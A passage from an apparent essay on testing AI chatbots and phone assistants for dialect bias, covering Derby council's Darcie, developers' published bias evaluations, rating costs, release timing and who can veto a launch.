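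One presenter's call is weak evidence of how often Darcie fails. But Hello Rayo's *AI used to fill 100 vacant jobs* reports that residents had complained to councillors about struggling to reach the council through its assistants. The earlier test could have missed the problem because it covered the online version, where people can type, whereas an accent matters most on the phone. Test calls by a dozen people from around the county might have revealed it in an afternoon.

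The council's later figures don't show whether the problem has gone. In 2026 Derby City Council reported in *Council's digital helpers mark three years of success* that 54 per cent of Darcie's cases were answered without staff, and that 77 per cent of residents who left feedback on the website were positive. The announcement doesn't mention dialect. The website feedback leaves out people who only phone, and residents whose cases were answered without staff did not necessarily get what they wanted.

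### What developers publish

The large AI companies report some tests for bias before they release a model. Their public descriptions are usually brief.

- OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists one bias test, a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation". First-person fairness concerns how a chatbot treats the person using it, which could include dialect but need not.
- OpenAI's older card for ChatGPT agent describes tests in several languages, with prompts that a language model had translated. For bias, the company used BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups.
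- Anthropic evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 for "bias and integrity", along with how it handles harmful requests and users' wellbeing. Anthropic also included bias in its tests of Claude Opus 5, released earlier in 2026.

The main safety points in the card for GPT-6 Astra concern cyber attacks, misuse and whether the model stays within its instructions. We found no dialect tests rated by native speakers in the documents we read, none of which came from Google. Companies may run such tests without publishing them, but until they publish the results, a council or a surgery cannot compare how well different products treat local callers.

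AI companies already have a precedent for holding back a model that fails a test. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks for behaviour the developers did not intend, before its own staff can use them. It introduced the requirement because of the model's ability to carry out cyber attacks. A company can reasonably argue that condescension is less dangerous than cyber attacks and deserves a shorter delay, but that does not justify skipping the test.

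### Cost, speed and the number of dialects

A large AI company could afford human ratings, although developers can object that they cost too much. For the strictest row in the table of severe replies, people would have to read 30,000 replies. At a minute each and $15 an hour, that is 500 hours and $7,500 for one variety, or nearly $580,000 for all 77 varieties in the eWAVE atlas. Recruiting, checking and supporting the raters would add a lot to this, but most studies need far fewer ratings. A doctor's surgery could not afford such testing, so the supplier should do it and show buyers the results by dialect. Healthwatch Doncaster found surgeries choosing a system with little information beyond a sales meeting.

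Speed is a more serious obstacle. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's list of its safety reports, shows October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the company had first documented in September. A two-month study would be out of date by the time it ended. A company can shorten the work by keeping a paid panel of dialect speakers and a fixed set of messages. For a small update, the panel compares the new replies with the old ones, which takes fewer ratings than a full study. The company needs to replace the messages from time to time, because engineers may otherwise improve the chatbot only on those messages.

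Nobody can test every dialect before every release, and each dialect also varies internally. Companies can instead sample by risk, starting with dialects that many customers use, dialects for which the automated audit found a large gap, and uses where a mistake could make someone lose medical care or housing. Derbyshire English would rank low for an American bank but first for Derby's council. This ranking will miss people who have already stopped using the product, so each round should also include a few dialects chosen at random.

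Testing many varieties creates false alarms too. Suppose an acceptable chatbot has a 10 per cent chance of failing any one test through bad luck. Over ten independent tests, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If a chatbot fails a test, the company can allow one larger test with new raters and accept its result, a rule also fixed in advance. This is fairer than blocking the release after any failure, which would usually block a good product, or repeating failed tests until the chatbot passes, which would let bad products through.

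### Who can stop a release

A company can test its system with dialect speakers and still ignore what it learns. The speakers write the messages, rate the replies and explain what hurt them, but the company sets the limits and decides whether to launch. Critics can fairly say that such a study uses people's work and gives them no influence. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in outside audits. Auditors can publish a bad result, but a chatbot's owner does not have to answer their questions or change anything.

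Healthwatch Doncaster argues that a surgery must ask patients before it adopts an AI receptionist, and that their answers must be able to change the outcome, "including the outcome of not doing it". In its view, telling patients afterwards does not meet the surgery's legal duty. But it can't make surgeries follow its guide. The local health authority can't order them to adopt such a system or to switch one off, because each surgery is an independent business.

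A company could go further and let a panel of dialect speakers set the largest acceptable gap, see the results and delay the release if the system exceeds that limit. But it is hard to decide who can speak for a community. AAE speakers disagree about whether a chatbot should use AAE at all, and a dozen panel members can't settle that for everyone. A delay could also keep a system from people who want it. Many younger patients in South Yorkshire prefer Emma to waiting on the phone, and people who speak little English can talk to it in their own language.

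For that reason, it may be easier to justify giving a panel power over a product's limits and default settings than over whether the product exists. Individual users also need a way to avoid the system that doesn't depend on a panel. Surgeries that use AI receptionists can keep a list of patients' phone numbers and put calls from those numbers straight through to a person, which solves the problem for most patients who struggle. But hardly any patients know about the list, and at some surgeries they can join it only by email or online form.
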